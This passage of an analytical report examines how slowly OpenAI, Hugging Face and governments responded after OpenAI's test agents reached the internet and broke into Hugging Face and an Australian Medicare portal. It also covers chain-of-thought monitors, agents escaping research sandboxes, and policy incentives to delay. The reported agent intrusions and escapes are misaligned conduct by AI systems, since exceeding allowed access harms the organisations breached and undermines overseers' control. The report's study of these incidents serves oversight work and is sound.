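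In early July, the responders took about five and a half hours from opening an incident to having a rebuilt server. On 19 July, they took about as long to stop the tests after the alert. Slow engineering therefore explains very little of the 55 days.

### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face reacted much faster than OpenAI. The first confirmed leak of Hugging Face's internal data came at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by an IT services company, puts the agents' last action just under two and a half days later, at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access. OpenAI took nearly 12 days, almost five times as long, to take the first steps to stop the tests after its agents regained internet access on 8 July. Hugging Face had ended the breach on its own systems a week before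 OpenAI contained its agents.

The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had to distinguish hacking it had asked for from hacking it had not. Hugging Face was looking for intruders in systems that customers use every day, where an attack has no innocent explanation. But OpenAI had more than six weeks of warnings before the breach began, while Hugging Face has not publicly reported receiving any.

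Hugging Face also had trouble understanding the attack as it happened. According to noze, several of the company's security tools produced signals during the attack, but nothing raised their priority, so staff did not connect them until later. The weekend may have made this worse, since 91% of the roughly 12,700 agent actions that investigators recovered for 11 to 13 July took place before Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

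OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends. That may be coincidence, and OpenAI has not said that staffing played any part. But agents work at full speed through weekends, when most organisations have fewer people on duty.

The agents' speed also means that a delay of a few days can matter, even though the doubling-time figures show that capability barely grows in that time. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to high-level control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours. A team that reviewed the previous day's alerts every morning could have missed the whole escalation.

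AI sped up Hugging Face's investigation, although the first models it tried were little help. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, but the safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests. The requests contained real attack commands, which look much the same whether an attacker or an investigator submits them. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights that it could run on its own machines, and says it then did in hours what would usually take days. It advises other companies to choose and check such a model before they need one. The refusals delayed the analysis by an unknown amount of time, but the team had already detected the intrusion.

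### What better monitoring would have changed

OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitoring, which might have caught its agents sooner. In this method, software reads the text in which a model reasons before acting and flags anything suspicious. Before the incident, OpenAI monitored many of its training runs and most of its staff's work with coding agents this way, but not these tests. OpenAI says the system it now uses would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. A page by 10 July would have come nine days before the alert that led to action, and a response as quick as the one on 19 July would then have prevented the breach.

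This claim is plausible, though it presents the monitors favourably. OpenAI also says it used hindsight to make the monitors in its investigation better at spotting the kinds of behaviour involved. If the current system benefited from the same work, it is no surprise that it catches this incident. It is harder to know how well it would catch a different one.

An earlier alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. The June alert arrived two weeks before the breach, early enough for almost any measure, but the staff who received it let the test continue. Detection worked for the May and June warnings. Monitoring would have helped more with the compromised server, which went unnoticed for nine days. A newer OpenAI rule says that for the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, such a rule would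 have required staff to justify continuing the run if somebody had classed the alert as severe.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, between the first sighting and the June alert, another OpenAI agent got into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the agent was researching public spending on medicines and accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The company emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September.

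Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), relaying OpenAI's account, says the company found the activity in mid-August while reviewing old training and test records after the Hugging Face breach. So for about eight weeks of those 84 days the access went unnoticed, and OpenAI then took nearly four more weeks to tell the agency. Without that breach to prompt a search, the access would probably have gone unnoticed for longer.

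OpenAI says it waited the remaining weeks because it wanted to complete its investigation and then give the affected agencies a detailed account. That reason is understandable, since an early message might have contained errors or caused needless alarm. But an agency could not check its systems for damage from an intrusion it had not heard about, and a short message would have been enough for it to start checking. OpenAI now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

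OpenAI had already shown that it could share information early. It reported the flaw in its internal server to the software's maker within a day, and it told Hugging Face about the agents on the day it linked them to Hugging Face's breach. The next day it published a statement that described its findings as preliminary. OpenAI may have told Hugging Face sooner than the Australian government because Hugging Face already knew about its breach, had announced it and held part of the evidence, while the Australian government knew nothing and so could not press for answers. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged that the company's procedures fell short. OpenAI published a framework for reporting such incidents six days after its email.

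### The pauses of August and September

After July, OpenAI took broader measures. On 18 August, 29 days after linking its agents to the breach, it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The post's reasons for caution were the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. The same day, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety.

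OpenAI says the pause covered only reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. Some smaller-scale training continued. On 26 August the company's largest planned run was still on hold, and OpenAI said the work had significantly set back its research.

Training was running again by September, when OpenAI had to stop it because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* says the company spotted the problem on 20 September and paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. These dates imply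 that OpenAI paused training the same day it spotted the problem.

The May and September incidents are the nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison. The sign was much the same in both: a model had reached the internet when it should not have. The first response took 55 days, and the second apparently took less than a day after staff noticed. The published dates do not show how long the model had access before that, so the full delay in September could be longer.

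Several things could explain why OpenAI responded faster the second time. It had been publicly embarrassed, its leaders were paying attention, and it had begun requiring chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in July, used tools in reinforcement learning or tests. A single comparison isn't enough to tell which of these mattered, or whether OpenAI will respond as quickly once memories of July fade.

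During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. They succeeded in several ways, and the company repaired the weaknesses they found. It then restarted training without a live internet connection, giving the models stored copies of web pages instead. This response was much more thorough than the early July repair, which lasted two days. It also disrupted training relatively little, since the pause took 11 days of a programme that runs for months. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened.

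The September incident also affects how to count the original delay. The containment on 20 July ended the immediate danger from the ExploitGym runs, so 55 days is a fair figure for that hazard. But it did not stop other models from reaching the internet from OpenAI's research systems. If the new arrangements work, the delay for that wider hazard was 128 days, from the first sighting to the restart without live internet access.

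### The cases compared

The first three rows below trace different warnings of the same hazard, so they are not independent cases.

| Case | Sign occurs | Noticed | Understood | Reaches someone able to act | Decision | Measure takes effect | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first sighting | 26 May | About 26 May | 19–20 July | By 19 July | 19 July | 20 July | 55 days |
| OpenAI, June alert | 27 June | 27 June | Partly, 27 June | 27 June | 27 June, to continue; 19 July, to stop | 20 July | 23 days |
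| OpenAI, compromised server | 26 June | 5 July | Partly, 5 July | 5 July | 5 July | 6 July, failed by 8 July; 20 July | 24 days |
| Hugging Face, intrusion | 11 July | By 13 July | By 13 July | By 13 July | By 13 July | 13 July | About 2.4 days |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | Mid-August | Not published | 10 September (agency told) | Not published | Not published | 84 days to notification |
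| OpenAI, September incident | By 20 September | 20 September | 20 September | 20 September | 20 September | 20 September (pause) | Under a day from noticing |

The slowest stage differs from row to row. After the first sighting, time passed before the right people understood the warning. After the June alert, staff made the wrong decision. In the Medicare case, most of the time passed before anyone noticed. No single reform would have shortened all these delays.

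Nearly all the dates come from the companies themselves. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour, but limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. Fortune (2026) reports this limit, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) confirms it. That period excludes the May sighting, the June advice and the failed repair. OpenAI's own judgement of those decisions also varies. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the public summary of the same day that they "should have".

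Five of the six rows concern OpenAI, so they can't show whether it is slower than its competitors. OpenAI may even look slower because it disclosed more. If it had published only its statement of 21 July, the first three rows would be missing, and it would appear to have responded to the Hugging Face case within a day.

The table also omits incidents that nobody has noticed. The Medicare case was found only because OpenAI searched its old records, and that search has continued. By 23 October, according to The Straits Times, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The table includes two of the affected organisations.

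## How quickly governments have responded to AI hazards

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. US officials therefore did not have to detect the breach or find out who was behind it, which was most of the work that had slowed OpenAI's own response. They only had to decide what to do and do it. By 4 December, 136 days later, Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI, and the main federal response was a one-page agreement that companies had signed voluntarily.

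Government responses are hard to date because governments can do a lot in public without changing what any developer does. Speeches, hearings and new task forces impose no requirements on anyone. In a voluntary arrangement, companies promise to do something but face no legal penalty if they stop, as they would under a binding measure. Either kind of measure can end a response delay, but only if companies keep their promises or someone enforces the law. Outsiders often cannot tell whether companies are keeping their promises.

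Counting from 21 July is also generous to the US government, which was already worrying about AI hacking in the spring.

### The June order

President Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May inviting developers to submit their most capable models for government security tests before release. Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026) reports that officials had grown nervous about powerful new models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Trump postponed the signing that day, saying he did not want to weaken the United States in its competition with China. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight lobbying campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks. Trump signed a very similar order on 2 June.

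The 12-day postponement hardly matters. But Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models* reports that the final order gives officials up to 30 days to examine a model, instead of the 90 first proposed. If the lobbying led to that cut, it limited what the government could learn about a model more than it delayed the order.

Trump gave agencies 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws, and 60 days to devise both a classified test of models' hacking ability and a framework for developers to volunteer their models. The 60-day deadline was 1 August, three weeks after OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face.

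Even a finished framework would probably not have prevented the breach, because it covers models that a developer is about to share with outsiders, and these agents escaped from OpenAI's own tests. The framework was also a smaller change than it sounds, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already been submitting models to the Commerce Department for voluntary testing for a few years, according to Reuters, and the order expressly rules out a mandatory licence.

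### The Accord and the task force

| Date | Days after OpenAI's announcement | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2026 | 2 | House members introduce two bills on frontier AI |
| 16 September | 57 | A senator blocks a bill requiring shutdown switches |
| 29 September | 70 | Six executives sign a voluntary accord; a senator blocks another AI safety bill |
| 4 October | 75 | Trump announces a task force |
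| 15 October | 86 | The task force adopts its charter |
| 3 November | 105 | Democrats win both houses of Congress |
| 4 December | 136 | Congress still has no agreed bill |
| 12 February 2027 | 206 | The task force's 120 days run out |

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the executives who signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI, which Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the same day. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), companies will monitor their models during training and deployment and prevent them from gaining unintended access to other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor will check those controls, and a board committee will oversee both.

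These promises address the July breach better than the June order does, because they cover models still in training. But OpenAI had tightened its monitoring weeks before Sam Altman signed the Accord, so the Accord may have changed little at the company whose agents had caused the alarm. Crowell & Moring also note that many developers already had internal safety teams and that President Biden brokered voluntary commitments with similar companies in 2023.

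The signing came ten weeks after the breach was announced, although a one-page document that needs no vote in Congress could have been ready within days of the breach. The timing suggests that the White House was responding to something other than the breach. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development, and the leaders of several rival companies agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Two days later Trump dismissed their calls and described the claim that AI would destroy the world as a "hoax". The signing came 17 days after the essay.

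Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, on 4 October 2026. Its 120 days began only when it adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), so they end on 12 February 2027. Members discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, although the leaders had warned companies that week against reporting incidents late. The members agreed to commission a study of AI risk from the president's council of science advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

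Ordering a study is sensible when officials don't know enough to act, but this one would have been more useful in July. At the doubling times discussed earlier, capability grows two- to threefold in 206 days, so the task force will advise on noticeably stronger models than the ones that prompted it.

### Congress

Congress at first seemed to respond quickly, with members introducing the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's announcement. The FRONTIER Act would require developers of the most capable models to plan for severe risks, report incidents and undergo independent audits. The AI Kill Switch Act would require them to keep a way of shutting their systems down.

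The FRONTIER Act is better understood as a response to Mythos that happened to be ready when the Hugging Face story broke. A bill like it takes more than two days to write, and its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, had already published its main ideas on 4 June in a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. LawAI, a legal research group, says the draft took months of negotiation and that Trahan joined because of the announcement of Mythos.

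As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), so its sponsors split it up. Eleven of the resulting bills cleared the Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The FRONTIER Act, which contains the rules on catastrophic risk, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and called the process "frustratingly slow".

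Senate negotiators were working on a different draft. It would give developers a "duty of care", a legal obligation to design their products to prevent catastrophes, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, published on 11 September. The draft would also let the commerce secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported. The negotiators had not settled how far the government could go in blocking a release.

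Lawmakers also had little time before the November election, with one week left in session in the House and about three in the Senate. Semafor's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reports that the leading negotiators, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, said on 29 September that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said he was frustrated that any committee vote would now have to wait until after the election.

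Two senators tried to pass AI bills by unanimous consent, a Senate procedure that takes minutes but fails if a single member objects. On 16 September, John Kennedy, a Republican, used it for a bill requiring advanced models to have a shutdown switch under the developer's control, but his fellow Republican Rand Paul objected. On 29 September, the Democrat Mark Warner tried it with a broader AI safety bill, and Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). The Senate then left Washington, and Warner did not expect it back until after the election.

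Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul objected because he feared an open-ended mandate would reach search engines and the software doctors use when prescribing drugs. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the dangers first. Kennedy refused because another study could cause further delay.

In terms of the action threshold, the two men mostly disagreed about C, the cost of acting. A shutdown switch is cheap for a handful of frontier models but would be expensive and rather pointless for every program that uses AI. Congress could have met much of Paul's concern with a narrower definition, which takes days to draft, but unanimous consent does not allow a bill to be amended once someone has objected.

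The election gave Democrats 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). AI seems to have mattered to voters. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. However, the poll combined the two topics, so some of those voters may have been thinking mainly about data centres' effect on their electricity bills.

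The new majorities have not agreed on a bill. Incoming members variously want independent audits, compulsory incident reports or a ban on superintelligence. Some Democrats favour a special committee on AI, but incoming committee chairs have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act to cover AI systems that help build their successors, and Lau and colleagues say she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. Every pending bill lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so most sponsors will have to start again.

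House members from both parties have also founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which intends to look into the causes of serious AI failures as they happen and advise Congress on its response. That could help when an incident is confusing, but in 2026 members of Congress had plenty of explanations of what had gone wrong.

Even with a larger Democratic majority, the president could veto AI legislation. Trump said on 14 September that existing authorities were adequate, which Reuters took as a sign that he would not sign new rules for AI. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so if every Democrat voted to override, they would also need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law.

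### The argument over voluntary measures

The administration has a reasonable case for relying on voluntary measures. Companies can adopt them at once because they need no legislation, and the government can change them as the technology changes. Regulators and prosecutors already have powers over companies that do harm. Binding rules could slow American developers but not Chinese ones. The companies have also been willing to cooperate. Altman said the June order "gets the balance right", and OpenAI paused its own training in August and September.

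Governments can act quickly under existing powers. In June, after researchers found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed export licences for them, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). Mills says this was the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights. The requirement was binding and did not need action by Congress.

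LawAI objects to this kind of improvisation. It argues that officials are using legally doubtful powers that weren't designed for frontier AI, and that the affected company gets no due process. Relying on old powers also limits which hazards a government can act on quickly. An export rule, for example, can restrict who abroad receives a model, but it does nothing about agents escaping from a test inside the United States.

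Critics of the Accord distrust the companies' incentives. Senator Elizabeth Warren told AP that the conduct of Nvidia's chief executive, who also signed the Accord, showed why Congress must pass laws. Nat Purser, of an organisation that supports compulsory audits, told AP that models' behaviour becomes harder to understand as they become more powerful, which is a better reason for acting soon. If she is right, delaying oversight will make it less effective.

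Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the National Security Agency to review powerful models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports his view that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. His bill partly addresses the complaint that compulsory review would hold companies back. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, extendable by another 30, and the developer could release it if the government missed the deadline. This protects companies from delays, but an overworked agency would let dangerous models through by default. Gottheimer announced the bill on 18 September and introduced it 53 days later, after the election.

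The main advantage of voluntary measures over legislation is speed, but the White House took 70 days to produce an agreement that mostly restated good practice, which weakens the argument for them. The administration could also have pursued both, obtaining the companies' promises in July and spending the autumn helping Congress make the useful ones binding. The Accord acknowledges that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time".

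### State laws

Several states have moved faster than Congress, but even the quickest took almost a year. California's legislature began work on SB 53, its frontier AI law, in January 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

California legislators introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, but Newsom vetoed it exactly a year before he signed SB 53. He asked a group of experts for advice, and they produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Counting from the introduction of SB 1047, California took about 23 months to put a frontier AI law into force.

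California's approach was close to what Paul proposed in the Senate, and it worked. The experts reported within nine months, and legislators used their advice in a law that the governor was willing to sign. But California had two advantages that Paul's committee would have lacked. One party controlled both the legislature and the governor's office, and a sponsor was ready with a new bill.

New York's legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, and the governor signed it that December. The lawyer Jonathan Tam notes in an overview of the state rules that the act takes effect in January 2027. The process will have taken 22 months, more than half of them after the signing.

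When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California's law had been in force for six months. New York's had been enacted about seven months earlier, but developers did not yet have to comply with it.

Illinois had passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, by early June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The annual audits it will require do not begin until 2028. Some preparation time is fair, since companies have to hire people and write procedures, and a state may have to decide who counts as a qualified auditor. But a longer wait makes the rules less likely to suit the models they eventually cover.

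Federal legislation could undo some of this. The House draft would suspend, for three years, state laws on how developers build their models, and Trahan's office said the draft would replace all three states' frontier laws with federal rules. If the suspension began before the federal duties took effect, developers would temporarily have fewer obligations than they do now. Trahan's rewritten bill reportedly overrides only weaker state laws, which would avoid the worst of this problem.

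On 18 November, California published recommendations for further AI safety legislation, including ways for the state to respond to emergencies. Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, says they are meant to close a gap in federal oversight.

### The European Union

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, long before most governments were thinking about frontier models. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Legislators added those rules during the negotiations, after chatbots had made the need for them obvious. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

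That was five years and three months after the proposal, but only 12 days after OpenAI's announcement. The Commission sent its first binding requests for information before the end of August. These requests don't make a model safer by themselves, but they put developers under a threat of fines that signing an accord does not. The EU could act within weeks of the breach because it had started years earlier, before anyone could have described the hazard.

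Starting early does not guarantee that rules will take effect on schedule. The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Those duties were due to apply from the same month. Companies that had prepared on time gained little from it, and others may reasonably expect the next deadline to be postponed too.

### What separates fast from slow responses

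Early in 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised images of real people without their consent, and several governments responded quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into the social network X under the Online Safety Act, which Parliament had passed in 2023. Quick government action is often attributed to public anger about an identifiable victim. The victims here were easy to sympathise with, but the authorities also had powers they could use straight away, and we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

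The Hugging Face breach helps to separate the two. It also had a named victim, a known culprit and worldwide publicity, yet the US government produced only voluntary measures in the following months. A company whose credentials were stolen admittedly attracts less sympathy than a teenager whose faked nude photograph is circulating, but sympathy alone would not have got a bill through eight committees and past a president who opposed it.

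Powers already in force seem more important. The Commerce Department could send Anthropic a letter because it already controlled exports, and the European Commission could demand answers in August because legislators had passed the necessary law in 2024. Where a government needed a new law, the process took at least a year, even in California. These are a few cases from one unusual year, and governments may have had powers ready for the hazards that were easiest to deal with.

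Governments can also be slow to use powers they already have. US law let the Commerce Department restrict companies that diverted advanced AI chips to China, and the department's agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, for suspected smuggling. Commerce handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025. On 29 October 2026, *The New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials considered a former Megaspeed executive to be a Chinese asset. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce put the company on its list of restricted foreign firms 25 days later, about a year after it first had both grounds for suspicion and the power to act.

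## Incentives to wait

Incentives might explain the Commerce Department's delay over Megaspeed, which a misread log or a missing law can't. The people who can act on a hazard often bear most of the burden of acting, while others would suffer most of the harm from waiting.

### Who bears the loss

The action threshold used earlier, C / (r × L), counts losses to everyone. A company that acts purely in its own interest counts only the share it expects to bear. If that share is s, holding a model back saves the company p × r × s × L on average, so it does so only when

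p > C / (r × s × L).

In the earlier example, holding the model back would cost $50 million and prevent 80% of $5 billion in damage, which gives a threshold of 1.25%. A company that expects to bear a tenth of the damage has a threshold of 12.5%.

| Share of the loss the company bears | Threshold | Holds back after one failed test (15% chance of danger)? | After two failed tests (77%)? |
|---|---|---|---|
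| 100% | 1.25% | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | 12.5% | Yes | Yes |
| 5% | 25% | No | Yes |
| 1% | 125% | No | No |

After one failed test, releasing the model would cause $615 million of preventable damage on average. A company that bears 5% of the damage would expect to lose about $31 million, which is less than the $50 million cost of holding back, so it releases the model even if its managers fully understand the test result. A company that bears only 1% would release the model even if it were certain of the danger.

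Victims can recover money only from a company they can identify, which keeps s low. Neither Hugging Face nor Services Australia could identify the intruder until OpenAI came forward. If a company expects victims to trace the harm to it only half the time, that halves its expected share.

Bankruptcy also limits the share of a disaster's losses that a company bears. A company worth $500 billion cannot pay for a $5 trillion disaster, so it bears at most a tenth of the loss, whatever the courts decide. That share shrinks as the disaster grows, so liability gives companies the least incentive to act early on the worst hazards.

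Bearing a larger share of the losses from a hazard can prompt earlier action. Some insurers refused to cover asbestos workers more than a decade before Britain introduced dust controls. They may have had no better evidence than the British government, but they would have had to pay the claims.

Acting can also cost a company more than it costs society. If a developer delays a model, it will lose some customers to a rival, but those customers still get a model, so for society the loss is mostly a transfer. If the developer in the example lost $100 million of business on top of the original $50 million, and bore a tenth of the damage, its threshold would rise from 12.5% to 37.5%, and one failed test would no longer be enough for it to act.

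### Pressures to act sooner

Several pressures work against waiting, mostly by raising s. Liability is the most direct. Crowell & Moring list two pending bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' operators and developers. But liability can make a company reluctant to look for problems. When OpenAI searched its old records for intrusions, it was also collecting evidence that victims could use against it. Legal protection for those who report might reduce this reluctance.

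Customers can punish a careless developer by leaving, but they care most about harm to themselves, and the victims of an AI agent that hacks are often strangers. Many customers also want the newest model as soon as possible.

Staff can push harder for early action because skilled researchers are difficult to replace and can embarrass an employer by resigning. Alberto says in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that safety concerns went mainstream after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. But staff who own shares in their employer also profit when it moves quickly.

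Reputation also gives developers a reason to act, but usually only once the public has heard about a problem. Sam Altman described the Hugging Face breach as the first he had experienced "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The warnings of May and June, which nobody outside the company knew about, did not lead to a pause.

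### A game between two companies

When two companies compete, each one's best choice depends on what the other does. Suppose companies A and B have similar models, and each model has failed one safety test. Each company can release its model or hold it back, which costs $50 million (C). If only one releases, it takes $100 million of business (M) from the other.

Suppose also that attackers need only one unprotected model, so the expected damage is the same whether one company releases or both do. Each company bears a tenth of that damage, even if only its rival releases, because a disaster would bring new rules and public distrust to the whole industry. Each company's expected loss (D) is then p × r × s × L, or about $60 million.

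The table shows the results in millions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | −50, −50 | −210, +40 |
| **A releases** | +40, −210 | −60, −60 |

If B waits, A gains $40 million by releasing and loses $50 million by waiting. If B releases, A loses $60 million by releasing and $210 million by waiting. Whatever B does, A does better by releasing, and the same is true of B. Both therefore release and lose $60 million each, although they would have lost $50 million each if both had waited. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which a developer that waits alone loses the most.

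A promise does not solve the problem, because each company would still gain by breaking it. Repeated dealings might help, since a company that cheats can expect its rival to stop cooperating afterward. But in this example cheating gains $90 million at once, while cooperation is worth only $10 million a round. A company would have to care about more than nine future rounds for keeping its promise to be more profitable, and few executives plan that many model releases ahead.

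If both models also fail a second, independent test, the probability of danger rises to 77%, and each company's expected loss from a release rises to about $300 million.

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | −50, −50 | −450, −200 |
| **A releases** | −200, −450 | −300, −300 |

If B holds back, A now does better to hold back too, because releasing would cost it $200 million. But if B releases, the damage will happen anyway, and A loses less by joining in. This is an *assurance game*, in which each company would pause if it were sure of the other. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, a company should hold back when

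q > (C + M) / D.

In the second table, the threshold is 150/300, so each company needs to be more than 50% confident in the other. In the first table, it is 150/60, or 250%, so no level of confidence is enough.

In an assurance game, letting each company see what the other is doing may be enough to get both to wait, but in a prisoner's dilemma someone has to penalise the company that releases. A law that made both companies wait would leave each better off in either game, so a company that would not wait alone can still sincerely ask for such a law.

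In this example, better evidence changed one game into the other without any change in the law, but only because the companies would bear a meaningful share of the loss. If each bore only 1%, D would be about $30 million after the second failed test, and both would prefer that neither paused. An agreement to wait can also fail if a third company takes customers from the two that made it.

### The pacing statements of 2026

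On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI (text reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

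MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes the letter's request that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. The letter does not call for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes the letter as a request for the ability to brake if needed, and notes that the signatories disagree with one another.

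Axios calls the companies' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma". That may be right, but many of the letter's signatories seem to be describing an assurance game, in which they would slow down if others did. The letter doesn't show which it is, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to slow down, and signing a letter is easy. Employees may also want something their company's owners do not.

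OpenAI's pauses in August and September are better evidence, because the company gave something up and did not wait for its competitors. So a developer can sustain a short pause alone, at least after a public embarrassment. Few customers will change supplier because a future model is two weeks late, which keeps M small. The incentives might differ for a year-long pause, which nobody has tried.

Dario Amodei's September essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, developers in the United States and other democracies would coordinate, and eventually there would be some coordination with other countries, including China. Anthropic committed only to the first step. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Altman said the next day that OpenAI welcomed federal safety rules but did not need to wait for them, or for an antitrust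 exemption, before starting work. He had already promised to accept outside evaluators too.

This is roughly what the game predicts. Both companies agreed to the step that is easy to take alone and put off the harder one, slowing down, until others would join. The evaluators could still help if they let each company check what its rival is doing, which would raise q. They would do less to stop a company that gains from releasing no matter what its rival does.

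Antitrust law makes the second step harder. When competitors agree to delay their products, customers may suffer as they would from a cartel. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from working together on safety even when cooperation is demonstrably beneficial. Amodei asked for waivers to remove this obstacle. Altman's view that work can start without a waiver is easier to defend for shared safety standards than for an agreement to slow down.

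Critics doubted Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is in the lead and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company might like a rule that freezes everyone's position. But a pause at the frontier would also give slower companies time to catch up, so the leader might not gain. Karpf's suspicion is a good reason to let someone other than Anthropic write the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules are unnecessary.

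### What voters reward

Elected officials have a similar incentive to wait, because a precaution hurts them politically when they adopt it and may earn them no credit when it works.

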